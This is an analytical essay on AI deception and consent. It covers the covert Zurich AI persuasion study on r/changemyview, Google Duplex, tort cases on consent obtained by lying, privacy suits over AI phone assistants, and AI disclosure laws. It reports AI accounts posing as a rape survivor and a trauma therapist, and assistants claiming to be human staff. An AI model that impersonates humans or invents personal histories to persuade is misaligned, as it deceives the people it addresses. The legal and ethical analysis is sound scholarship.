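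The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended, and asked to debrief the forum. The moderators asked for an apology and a promise not to publish. According to The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025), the researchers refused. On April 26, the moderators told the members about the experiment.

They had also complained to the university, which issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but declined to block publication. The university replied that the project yielded important insights and that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and said the company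 would send formal legal demands. The researchers decided within days not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also apologized and permanently stopped using the data. One of them told a colleague that the team had received dozens of death threats.

### Whether disclosure would have spoiled the study

The researchers argued that "an unaware setting was necessary". In comments quoted in The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), they said that consent-based experiments can't reproduce how people behave when they don't know someone is trying to persuade them. Malicious users of AI won't disclose that they are using it, so a study in which everyone knows about the AI may underestimate the danger.

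This is a serious argument, but it misdescribes the forum. People who post on r/changemyview ask commenters to persuade them, but in this case they did not know who was persuading them or that an experiment was going on. The necessity claim therefore holds only if people would have responded differently to the same arguments had they known that an AI wrote them.

If that is right, the truth about the author was material, and the researchers expected it to be. Krafft and colleagues observe that researchers deceive people because they expect them to behave differently otherwise. A stronger scientific case for concealment therefore also strengthens the subjects' complaint that they were not told something that mattered to them. The study may still have been justified, since a waiver exists to let valuable research proceed without consent, but the researchers cannot say that the AI's involvement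 was a trivial detail that no member would care about.

The researchers could have answered much of their question without experimenting on r/changemyview, including whether AI can out-argue people or affect what they do. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, and the moderators cited this as research that did not experiment on unwilling people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in experiments involving 6,923 people. The AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, and raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as the canvassers did.

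Concealed persuasion is harder to study with volunteers, but Kalla (2026) did so in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 participants to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing its aim. It moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, or one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. These results suggest that hiding an attempt to persuade may matter less than the Zurich team feared, and that the high success rate on r/changemyview may be partly because people there had invited the argument.

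Neither study fully replaces the Reddit experiment. Kalla's participants were using a chatbot and had no reason to take it for a fellow citizen. A researcher who wants to know whether AI accounts can pass as members of a real community and win its trust may have no way to find out if everyone must consent beforehand.

Even then, the researchers could have asked the moderators. Hurst compares the forum to a school, where a researcher would approach the administration before studying the pupils. The moderators could not have consented on behalf of each member, but they could have set limits, announced in general terms that studies might take place, or refused. They later said that they would have refused, but a refusal by people entitled to refuse does not by itself make a study impracticable in the relevant sense.

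### Whether the messages did little harm

The researchers also pointed out that they had checked each comment for harmful content. Reddit had hidden 21 of their 34 accounts from other users within two weeks, and the remaining 13 posted a total of about 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that receives about 7,000 a day. Most of the comments The Atlantic's reporter read seemed reasonable. If someone who posted about teachers' pay received a good argument and changed her mind, it is hard to identify any harm to her.

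This defense is persuasive for the comment about teachers' pay but not for the invented survivors. Hurst thinks the AI posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. She admits she might not have foreseen it if she had sat on the committee. The researchers had less excuse, because they were reading the comments during the experiment and could have stopped.

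Suppose a woman describes her own assault in reply to the AI posing as a rape survivor. She thinks she is writing to someone who has been through something similar, but that person does not exist, and the researchers treat the exchange as part of an experiment she has not agreed to join. They wrong her even if she never finds out and suffers no distress, just as a doctor wrongs a patient by secretly enrolling him in a harmless drug trial. She cannot object to the researchers reading her reply, however, because anyone on Reddit may read it.

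The experiment also risked harming the forum as a whole. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots (Retraction Watch, which quotes her, spells her name Sara). Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told The Washington Post that he felt violated; he had joined because he thought the forum was a "safe human place" for exchanging ideas. Defenders of the study can reply that the distrust is justified because other people's bots may already be there, but that is a reason to warn members about bots rather than add more.

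In 2016, Krafft and colleagues proposed rules that this design would have broken. They advised researchers to use covert bots only in communities where bots were already present, to have the bots behave like ordinary users, and to avoid explicit deception and becoming "unduly personal". They also recommended human supervision for sensitive topics, which the Zurich team provided. A reviewer could catch an abusive comment, but the review did not protect against a false biography that the reviewer was willing to post.

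### Later rules for researchers and bots

The ethics committee at Zurich said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Coordination would address the failure to consult the moderators, but a determined researcher could still go ahead if the committee's opinions remain advisory.

Reddit also changed its own rules. In May 2025 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced tighter checks to keep out bots that resemble humans (Gülen, 2025). In March 2026 he set out a fuller policy (PPC Land, 2026). Permitted automated accounts will carry an "[App]" label, and Reddit may ask a suspicious account to confirm that a human is behind it. Individual communities can still ban AI-written text, but Reddit has no site-wide rule against it.

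The new checks might not expose another experiment like the one from Zurich. One method Reddit is considering is a passkey, which requires a physical action such as touching a fingerprint reader. A researcher who reviews each AI-written comment before posting it could pass that check, because a human is operating the account.

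## Two low-stakes phone calls: Google Duplex and a Domino's order

Research subjects may refuse to join a study even if it would do them no harm. A hairdresser's receptionist or someone ordering a pizza has much less to refuse. If a hidden AI always invalidated consent, it would do so in these calls too, and few people would believe that. Ordinary phone calls are therefore a good test of when a hidden AI invalidates consent.

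### A haircut booked by software

In May 2018, at its annual developer conference, Google demonstrated Duplex, software that makes phone calls on a user's behalf. Android Central's *What is Google Duplex?* describes a 60-foot screen showing the words of a call to a hairdresser. The software used pauses and "ummms" as it arranged an appointment, and the person who took the booking did not seem to know that the caller was a machine. Google also showed the software making a restaurant booking, and the crowd cheered.

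Duplex's hesitations were meant to make it sound natural. Leviathan and Matias (2018), two Google engineers, complained in *Google Duplex* that people still had to talk to "stilted computerized voices". They wanted people to speak normally, without adapting to a machine, according to the NZ Herald. Kuss and Leenes (2020), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, add that Duplex matched the speed of its replies to what the other speaker would expect. These features make a call easier to follow, but they also lead the listener to think the caller is human. An obviously synthetic voice could be just as clear by saying "one moment".

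Fortune (2018) reported that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration horrifying and Silicon Valley "ethically lost, rudderless". Google's engineers had said they wanted to make the *intent* of each call clear so that businesses understood the context. Two days after the announcement, the company went further and promised a product "with disclosure built-in". It did not explain how the disclosure would work, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*.

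The earlier promise, about intent, matters more to consent. The receptionist gave no permission by talking, but she did reserve a time for a customer who wanted a haircut. She was right about the customer, the haircut and the time, and was mistaken only about who was asking for the appointment.

Suppose a rival salon used the same software to fill her Saturday with bookings for customers who did not exist. She would be wrong about the bookings themselves, and they would be just as worthless if a human caller had made them. Or suppose she had asked Duplex whether it was a real person and it had said yes. That would be a worse deception and might entitle the salon to cancel, but she would still have booked a haircut for someone who wanted one.

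Google also needed the receptionist's permission to use her voice in a product launch, where it played the call to a conference hall. She did not give that permission by agreeing to book a haircut, so unless Google asked her separately, it did not have it, whether or not she believed the caller was human.

Kuss and Leenes call human-sounding agents "designed to deceive" and worry that such agents will manipulate people. But the definition of manipulation they borrow from the philosopher Anne Barnhill covers influence that is typically against the victim's interest. A salon wants bookings, so Duplex deceived the receptionist without manipulating her in that sense. Their worry about what these agents could learn by listening is more persuasive. They cite research that used speech to help identify Parkinson's disease. If a caller's software analyzed the receptionist's voice for signs of illness,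 it would be collecting health information she had never offered.

### Fake patients at an eye clinic

Torts are civil wrongs, such as battery and trespass, for which a victim can sue. American judges in tort cases have had to explain why consent can be valid despite a lie, even when the victim would have refused if he had known the truth. Posner (1995) gives the best-known explanation in *J.H. Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies, Incorporated*.

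The Desnick Eye Center had 25 offices and performed more than 10,000 cataract operations a year, mostly on elderly patients whose surgery the government paid for. In 1993 an ABC television producer persuaded Dr. Desnick to let a crew film at his main office in Chicago. According to the complaint, the producer promised a fair program with no undercover surveillance. ABC meanwhile sent seven people with hidden cameras to offices in Wisconsin and Indiana, where they posed as patients and asked for eye examinations. The broadcast accused the clinic of recommending unnecessary surgery. The clinic and two of its surgeons sued, partly for trespass.

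Posner held that the fake patients were not trespassers, even though the clinic would not have admitted them had it known why they had come. He reasoned that if every such lie invalidated consent, a restaurant critic who hid his identity, a dinner guest who pretended to be a friend, and a shopper who falsely told a car dealer he had found a lower price elsewhere would all be trespassers.

But a busybody who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader is a trespasser. Posner wrote that the difference "can have nothing to do with fraud; there is fraud in all the cases." It depends on what trespass law protects, which is a person's control of his property. A restaurant owner wants customers, and the critic is one. A homeowner doesn't want strangers in his house unless they have a job to do there, and the busybody doesn't have one.

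The fake patients had entered offices that were open to anyone who wanted an eye examination. They recorded their own conversations with doctors who were doing their jobs, disrupted nothing and exposed no intimate details of anyone's life. Posner contrasted this with *De May v. Roberts* (1881), in which a doctor intruded on a woman's privacy by bringing a curious friend to her childbirth and passing him off as an assistant.

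A salon's phone line is much like the clinic's door, because the salon invites strangers to call and ask for appointments. Duplex called to ask for one and revealed nothing about the receptionist's private life to its user, so her consent to the call is still valid on Posner's reasoning. Software that called a widow at home and posed as a new neighbor to get family news from her would be closer to the fake meter reader.

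This test is weak because its result depends on how the judge describes what the victim wanted. The restaurant owner wants customers but may not want critics. The clinic wanted patients, and the testers were not really patients. Posner admitted that the lines "are not bright" and "are not even inevitable". Levmore (2007), in *Judging Deception*, observes that these cases look alike to academics because they all involve deception, but they are still separate problems for a judge. English judges set a similar limit in sexual cases by asking whether the lie concerned the nature of the act or the identity of the person, and have had the same trouble with descriptions.

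Posner also rejected the claim that ABC had defrauded Dr. Desnick with its promises. He thought a successful businessman could protect himself with "a minimum of skepticism" about investigative journalists. This part of his reasoning applies poorly to Duplex, since a receptionist in 2018 had no reason to suspect that a hesitant caller was software, though she would have more reason today.

### Supermarket clerks and a false subpoena

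Consent can remain valid despite a lie and still have limits. In the Fourth Circuit's *Food Lion, Incorporated v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc* (1999), two ABC reporters had used false résumés to get jobs at Food Lion supermarkets, one as a deli clerk and the other as a trainee meat wrapper. Over a combined three weeks of work, they secretly recorded about 45 hours of video. A jury found that they had trespassed both by entering with permission obtained through lies and by betraying their employer once inside.

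The appeal judges upheld only the second finding. They followed Posner and said they knew of no case in which a lie on a résumé had made a new employee a trespasser as soon as they arrived for work. But Food Lion had let the reporters into its back rooms to wrap meat, and filming there for another employer's benefit went beyond that permission. The judges also rejected a claim for the reporters' wages, because Food Lion had paid them for turning up and doing the work, and a supervisor had said one of them would "make a good meat wrapper". Food Lion ended up with $2, although a jury had awarded it more than $5.5 million in punitive damages for fraud.

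The wage ruling suggests how courts might treat an AI system that says it is a member of staff. If the system takes a pizza order correctly, the customer has received the service she wanted, despite the lie about who provided it. Secretly recording the call is a separate issue.

A lie can also void permission to see information. In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones*, Kozinski (2004) considered a lawsuit in which one side had subpoenaed the opposing company's internet provider, demanding every email the company's staff had sent or received. A magistrate later called the subpoena "patently unlawful". The provider, which had no lawyer, offered a sample of 339 messages. Most had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and many were personal or legally privileged.

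The defendants argued that the provider had authorized them to read the emails. Kozinski disagreed, using trespass law to interpret a federal statute that protects stored messages. He held that permission is invalid if someone knowingly exploits a mistake about the essential nature of the access. The provider thought it was cooperating with an official inspection, but it was helping with "private snooping". It made no difference that the provider could have objected. But Kozinski accepted that the restaurant critic was not a trespasser, even if the owner would have turned him away.

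The false subpoena invaded the privacy of email, which is the interest the statute protects, so the decision is consistent with *Desnick*. But the provider knew which messages it was handing over, so a lawyer could as easily have argued that the lie concerned only its reason for doing so. Kozinski himself called these distinctions "fine and sometimes incoherent".

### Fischer's criticism of the inducement rule

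Fischer had made a similar complaint in 1977 about the rule that consent remains valid despite a lie about the reason for giving it. One of his examples was *Bartell v. State* (1900), in which a self-described magnetic healer had an eighteen-year-old patient undress and touched her indecently during a massage. One scholar classified this as a lie about the reason, because she knew what he was doing and was wrong only about whether it would cure her. The Second Restatement of Torts classified it as a lie about the act, because she did not know that the touching was sexual. The court convicted him without using either label.

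Fischer thinks the rule is even less convincing for trespass. Under the First Restatement, fraud always invalidated consent to enter land. The Second replaced that provision with a reference to its general rule on consent, which in effect reversed it. Fischer suspects the reversal was accidental, since the drafters said they made the change to avoid duplication and kept citing *De May v. Roberts* and other cases that support the old rule.

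Fischer says that when deceived people lose in court, their consent was still invalid, but their claims failed for other reasons. In one New York case, a woman traveled to Panama to be a governess and found that her employer ran a brothel. The court upheld a kidnapping conviction. Two years later, another New York court refused to call it kidnapping when a man traveled to Mexico for honest work and found that the pay was lower than promised. Both victims knew where they were going but were wrong about why. Fischer says the kidnapping law was meant to protect people from the first kind of treatment but not from the second.

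This explanation works, but it brings Fischer close to Posner, who also asks what interest a particular law protects. The main difference is that Fischer calls the consent invalid and then looks for a reason to deny the claim, while Posner calls it valid for that claim. Posner considered treating the restaurant critic as a trespasser with a good excuse, and dismissed most such efforts as "little better than evasions". Posner's view is more convincing, because it is odd to tell a diner that he is trespassing but that nobody can do anything about it. Fischer concedes in his conclusion that consent can be valid for some purposes and not others.

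His article also contains a simpler answer to the Duplex case. A pedestrian whose arm brushes another's in a crowd commits no battery, even without consent, because the contact is neither harmful nor offensive. Similarly, a call about a haircut doesn't need the receptionist's consent, so someone can believe that fraud always invalidates consent and still think she has no claim.

### A pizza order and an unseen company

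In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered a call that did need consent. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a delivery. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's and asked how it could help. She placed her order and gave her name, address and credit card details, believing only Domino's was on the line.

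She alleges in her complaint that the call went to the servers of ConverseNow, a company that supplies restaurants with AI phone assistants. The company operates in more than a thousand stores and handles millions of conversations a month. She also alleges that the assistant introduces itself by name and claims to be a store employee. ConverseNow's human agents may listen in to help with difficult orders, and the company's privacy policy says it uses the information to improve its products and advertisements.

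Taylor sued under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, and ConverseNow asked Judge Susan Illston to dismiss the case. Illston refused on August 11, 2025, without deciding whether ConverseNow had broken the law.

Section 631 of the act forbids learning the contents of a call in transit without the consent of everyone on it. The parties to a call are exempt, since nobody can eavesdrop on their own conversation. In one California case, a man who taped his own phone call was not liable. In another, someone who secretly listened to a man's call with his ex-wife could be liable, even though she had asked him to listen. ConverseNow said it was like the tape recorder, a tool that Domino's used, while Taylor said it was like the listener.

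Judges disagree about when a company counts as an outsider to a call. Some ask whether it merely extends its client's abilities, like a vendor that stores recordings for the client to replay. Others, including Illston, ask whether it is *capable* of using the conversation for its own purposes. The maker of a tape recorder gets no use from the recordings, but ConverseNow allegedly used the calls to improve what it sold to other restaurants. Illston therefore treated it as an outsider, and Taylor had not agreed to its presence.

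ConverseNow also argued that it must be a party to the calls because the callers never reached Domino's. Illston rejected this too, writing that customers dial Domino's and think they are talking to Domino's, when ConverseNow has redirected the call. Accepting the argument would have let a company escape the law by taking over the whole conversation instead of part of it.

Section 632 forbids secretly recording a confidential communication. ConverseNow's lawyers told Illston that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms." She called this flippant and found that Taylor's complaint about the recording of her name, address and card number was enough for the claim to proceed at this stage.

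None of this depended on the voice being artificial. The order describes the voice that Taylor heard as automated, and does not say that she took it for a person. Varying the facts shows what the section 631 claim does depend on:

| Who answers the call | Likely result on Illston's reasoning |
|---|---|
| An AI system that Domino's runs itself and keeps to its own uses, which says it is an employee | No claim, because nobody outside the conversation is listening |
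| A human at an outside company that uses calls for its own purposes, which the caller does not know | The claim can proceed |
| ConverseNow's assistant, as Taylor alleged | The claim can proceed |
| ConverseNow's assistant, after the caller has heard about the company and its uses and agreed | No claim, because the caller has consented |

The first and second rows matter most. The lie about being an employee makes no difference if Domino's is the only listener, and a real human voice does not help if an outsider is listening. Section 632 is stricter because it also covers secret recording by a party to the call.

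Illston's test could reach too far. Almost any company that stores data is capable of using it for something, so a supplier might be liable for a use it never made. The objection is reasonable, but it is weaker in this case because Taylor alleged that ConverseNow had actually used the calls.

Her claim is also simpler than most complaints about deception. She had not given ConverseNow any permission, because she did not know it was on the call, so she did not have to show that a lie had invalidated her consent. Her permission for Domino's to hear her card number and charge her for a pizza was valid.

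### An AI that listens to a dentist's calls

Five months later, on January 13, 2026, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a similar complaint, *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*. The plaintiff had phoned her dentist's office. Cahoy, a lawyer who defends companies against class actions, explains that an outside firm, Heartland, answered the calls and used an AI service to analyze them. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that the service, from RingCentral, produced transcripts, summaries and an assessment of the callers' mood. The plaintiff said nobody had told her about the service.

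She sued only under the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts a communications provider that intercepts calls "in the ordinary course of its business". The judge held that listening to and analyzing calls was RingCentral's business, since it sold itself as an AI-powered phone service, and that using the calls to refine its AI was at least incidental to that service. The judge also found that Heartland was not liable for using RingCentral's service.

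Illston thought that using calls to improve a product made ConverseNow an outsider, while the Illinois judge thought it was a normal part of providing the product. Much of the difference comes from the statutes, because Taylor sued under California law and did not have to overcome the federal exemption. Farley and Saladrigas expect future plaintiffs to prefer states with similar laws. In November 2025, another federal court in California applied the same capability test as Illston and allowed claims against Invoca, a call-analysis company.

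*Lisota* does not imply that the caller had consented, because a company can have a legal excuse for listening to someone who never agreed to it. The judge accepted that secret listening was enough of an injury for her to sue over, but found that the federal act permitted it. The dismissal left her free to try again.

The AI in *Lisota* listened without speaking, so the plaintiff could not have mistaken it for a human. Other disputes over ordering food by phone have also concerned what companies record or store from the call. ClassAction.org's *Domino's Illegally Captures Illinois Customers' Voiceprints During Calls, Class Action Says* describes a 2024 lawsuit alleging that ConverseNow's technology stored customers' voiceprints at 57 or more Domino's stores. National Law Review's *PIZZA PRIVACY PROBLEM* reports another lawsuit, filed in Michigan on behalf of Californians, over secret recording.

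In June 2026 the rival chain Papa John's defeated a recording claim because of the type of phone system involved. Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026) reports that the judge limited a different section of the California act to calls in which neither side uses an internet phone line. A customer's claim could therefore succeed or fail depending on the type of phone line, even if the conversation and the customer's false belief about who was listening were the same.

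MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (2026) reports that ConverseNow had agreed by early June 2026 to settle Taylor's case, but gives no terms. The case will therefore probably not establish whether such a claim would win at trial. Illston's ruling shows only that one can get past a motion to dismiss.

### What a caller in Europe would have to know

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is more explicit about what makes consent to data use valid. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For consent to be informed, the person must know at least which organization is responsible for the data and what it will use the data for. The organization must also tell her beforehand that she can withdraw her consent, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting.

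A pizza restaurant in Lisbon would not need consent to use a caller's address for a delivery, because the regulation allows a business to use the data it needs to carry out a contract. Training an AI model on the call is a separate purpose that needs its own legal basis. The company training the model could not rely on consent if the caller knew nothing about the company or the training. It might instead argue that it has a legitimate interest in improving its product, which is another possible legal basis.

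These requirements concern the organization and its purposes, so a caller could validly consent to the use of her data while believing that the voice is human. Kuss and Leenes concluded in 2020 that European privacy law offered some protection against manipulative agents but did not yet address machines that sound like people. Legislators have since written separate rules on disclosing the use of AI.

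### Millions of small deceptions

A company could defend calls like these as harmless, and the best reply is that companies make so many of them. A single call does almost no harm, since the salon gets a customer and the caller gets a pizza. But ConverseNow handles millions of conversations a month, and a deception that barely harms each person can do a great deal of harm in total.

Part of what callers lose is time and courtesy. If callers made two million orders a month and spent five seconds of each call on a greeting and a thank-you that they would have skipped with a machine, that would add up to almost 2,800 hours a month. But many people are polite to machines anyway, and an assistant that answers at once may save callers more time than they spend thanking it.

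The argument about time is stronger for Duplex. A call to a salon takes a minute of the caller's time as well as the receptionist's, so people don't usually ring twenty salons to compare prices. Software could call all twenty while the user did something else, and nineteen of the receptionists would each spend a minute on a customer they would never see. If receptionists knew the caller was software, they could keep the call short or refer it to a website, but a convincing human voice makes this harder.

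The loss of trust is more serious. People are patient with a hesitant stranger on the phone because they assume a person is struggling to explain something. Once they learn that software can produce the same hesitations, they have less reason to be patient. The next caller who stammers may be a person who needs help, and he may get less patience because of a deception he had no part in.

That makes it difficult to treat the total as an objection about consent. The stammering caller gave Google no permission, and the receptionist could not give it for him. Adding up valid permissions also doesn't produce an invalid one. A clerk who steals one cent from each of a million bank accounts has committed a large theft because every cent was stolen, while a shop that earns one cent on each of a million sales has just made a profit. Counting the calls shows how much is at stake, but not whether each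 call was more like the theft or the sale.

Each call is plausibly a small wrong, because lying to people is disrespectful even when it does them no harm. A million small acts of disrespect are worse than one. But these are wrongs of deception, and the receptionist's booking is still valid no matter how many other receptionists the software has fooled.

The aggregate objection is therefore a good argument about policy. An individual has little reason to sue over five wasted seconds, and damages for one call would not restore anyone's trust in the telephone. A general duty to disclose could address the problem and would add a short sentence to each call. Legislators could impose it without deciding that any haircut booking or pizza order was void. They would have to weigh it against the risk that people will hang up on machines out of prejudice, including when the machine is calling for someone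 who finds phone calls difficult.

Scale does matter to consent in one respect, the use of callers' words. ConverseNow said on its website that processing "millions of live conversations each month" made its system improve faster. A single pizza order is worth almost nothing as training data, but the whole collection is valuable. A caller who orders dinner has not thereby agreed to help build that collection, and telling her that the voice is artificial would not amount to getting her permission.

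## Laws that require bots to identify themselves

Several legislatures have required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, without changing the law of consent. These laws differ mainly in what triggers the duty to disclose. The trigger is the company's intention in one jurisdiction, and in others it is the impression a reasonable person would form, a question from the user, or the start of a conversation.

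### California's bot law

The oldest of these rules has been in force since July 2019. To show a breach of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, someone has to prove four things:

1. The company used a bot to communicate online with a person in California.
2. It intended to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
3. Its purpose was to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
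4. It did this to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

The third requirement is easy to overlook. The internet company in the router case may want customers to think that Daniel is human, but it tells them the truth about the router and the price. It has probably not broken this law unless Daniel's remark about his busy morning counts as deceptive "content". The company behind Lena is more exposed because it sells the messages themselves, and they include the claim that she is a real woman. It could still avoid liability if nobody there intended users to believe that claim.

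Schwartz (2019), a lawyer writing as the law took effect, pointed out that it mostly doesn't apply to public-service bots because they don't try to influence what people buy or how they vote. It probably doesn't cover phone calls from software like Google's Duplex either, since it applies only to online communication. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the law, but the bill stalled in committee that August.

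### The European Union's duty to inform

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, is much broader. Whether or not there is a sale or an intention to deceive, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The only general exception, in the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, is when this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

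Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it to use under its own name. An internet company that builds its own support chatbot is the provider. If the company instead uses another firm's finished product, the duty falls on that firm.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the exception narrowly, limiting it to cases that leave an average user with "almost no doubt" that they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national regulators are likely to follow them. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies for the exception, as does a character in a single-player video game. A lifelike robotic pet does not qualify, nor does a help-desk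 chatbot if users may take its replies for a human's. The Commission adds that people can know chatbots exist without recognizing one. A company in Europe would therefore have to make sure the router customer was told that Daniel is a bot, even though she would be unwise to assume that Daniel is human.

The Commission also lists notices that are insufficient on their own, including a clause in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant", and a general statement that a website's services use AI. OnlyFans' disclosure about third parties, which helped it in an American court, would fail this standard if the third party were an AI system.

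One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions, health advice and conversations with elderly people. It also expects a system to disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks what it is or the conversation suggests they are confused. Meta's Big sis Billie chatbot gave no such reminders or disclosures.

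The Commission asks for more disclosure from AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. An agent that phones a salon, for example, should disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is calling for. The second fact is often more useful to the receptionist, because the salon benefits from a booking only if a real customer wants it.

The duty does not cover AI-written replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main person in the conversation. An agency could therefore keep its chatters, have software draft every message, and argue that no notice is due. The Commission warns that the mere possibility of human review is not enough, but a chatter who reads each draft before sending it might satisfy the test. The Act also exempts systems that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crime, and the Commission gives AI undercover agents as an example. Police with the right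 legal authority could run an automated version of the officer in *Monica* without telling anyone it was software.

Companies have no extra time to comply with the AI Act's requirement that bots identify themselves. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Act's grace period covered only the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and it ended on December 2, 2026.

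### Disclosure when the user asks

The law firm ZwillGen lists Utah, along with Colorado, Maine and the EU, as having disclosure rules similar to California's. Under Utah's general rule, which dates from 2024 and was amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose this only if the customer clearly and unambiguously asks whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. Stricter rules apply to some licensed professions.

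A rule that requires bots to identify themselves only when clearly asked targets the worst kind of deception, a false answer to a sincere question, and spares everyone else a notice they may not want. But it doesn't protect people who never suspect they are talking to an AI, and they are the most thoroughly deceived. It could also exclude people who need protection but ask an ambiguous question. Thongbue Wongbandue, for example, asked the chatbot Billie whether she was real, and a company could argue that "real" might mean "sincere".

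### Companion chatbots in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If such a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into believing it is human, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is not. The operator must always give this notice to users it knows to be minors, and must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest that they take a break.

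The statute excludes bots used only for customer service, some video-game characters, and smart speakers that don't form relationships. It would cover Lena but not Daniel.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires a notice at the beginning of any AI companion interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human. The rule has no reasonable-person test, and Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* points out that it applies to users of all ages.

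New York's legislators were also worried about users who know they are talking to an AI. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), Assembly member Alex Bores describes such people beginning to treat the AI as human and developing feelings for it. He hopes a reminder will interrupt that process. These users are not deceived, so the reminder has a different purpose from protecting consent.

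Both companion laws are in force, although California's may soon change. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills in September 2026 to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions. Another bill, listed in LegiScan's *CA SB300*, would amend the section containing the notice requirement and was before an Assembly committee in July. A California law signed in September normally takes effect the following January unless legislators pass it as urgent, so the 2025 notice rule should still apply in December 2026.

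### Penalties, and what happens to the contract

A company that breaks one of these rules faces different consequences in different places:

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Who can act on a breach | What the company may have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | An intention to deceive, in a sale or an election | Regulators and perhaps customers, through unfair-competition law | Depends on the unfair-competition claim |
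| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Direct interaction, unless the AI is obvious | Regulators, on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Utah | A clear question from a consumer | State consumer-protection officials | Up to $2,500 per violation in administrative fines |
| California companion law | A chatbot that would mislead a reasonable person, or a known minor | Anyone the breach has injured | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
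| New York companion law | The start of a conversation, then every three hours | The state attorney general | Up to $15,000 per day |

Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* explains that the law gives customers no direct right to sue, so they would have to try unfair-competition law. New York's AI companion law also gives users no direct right to sue, and its fines go to a suicide-prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. For smaller companies, the maximum EU fine is the lower of the two figures.

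None of these rules voids the user's consent or contract. California's companion law comes closest to compensating the user for being deceived. He must show an injury, but a court does not have to decide whether his consent was valid. Suppose the man who paid $20 a month for six months of Lena's messages shows that the company gave him no notice and that he would not have paid if it had. He could claim at least $1,000, whereas cancelling the contract would have recovered at most $120.

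The laws also preserve his other claims. California's companion statute expressly adds to the company's duties under other laws, so he could still sue for misrepresentation. A missing notice might help his case by making it harder for the company to say it had no reason to think the AI's identity mattered, though it would not prove that he was deceived.

European consumer law deals more directly with the contract. The European Commission says the use of AI may be an essential characteristic of a chatbot subscription or an AI companion. If so, the trader must disclose it before the customer is bound, even where the use of AI is obvious. Another EU directive prohibits traders from misleading customers about a service's main characteristics. Since 2022 it has also required member states to offer harmed consumers remedies, which can include a right to end the contract, much as if it were voidable.

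Whether a company broke a notice rule is a poor test of whether a user consented. A New York company that omits the required three-hour reminder breaks the law even if every user knows the companion is software. A company can also display a compliant notice to a user who doesn't see or understand it, and he may then permit something he would have refused had he known.

### Why a legislature might prefer a notice

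Suppose 10,000 people have subscribed to Lena. To decide who validly consented, a court would have to find out what each subscriber believed, whether they had asked if Lena was human, and whether the truth would have been a dealbreaker. Some would have known all along. Others might honestly misremember, because people who are embarrassed by a discovery can easily feel certain that they would never have agreed. An official enforcing New York's law only has to open the app and check whether the notice appears.

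The OnlyFans fans lost their fraud claims partly because they had not shown which statements each fan relied on. A notice rule doesn't require proof of reliance to establish a breach, though a user who sues in California must still show that the breach injured them. California's older bot law has less of this advantage because it requires proof of the company's intent, and companies seldom put an intention to deceive in writing.

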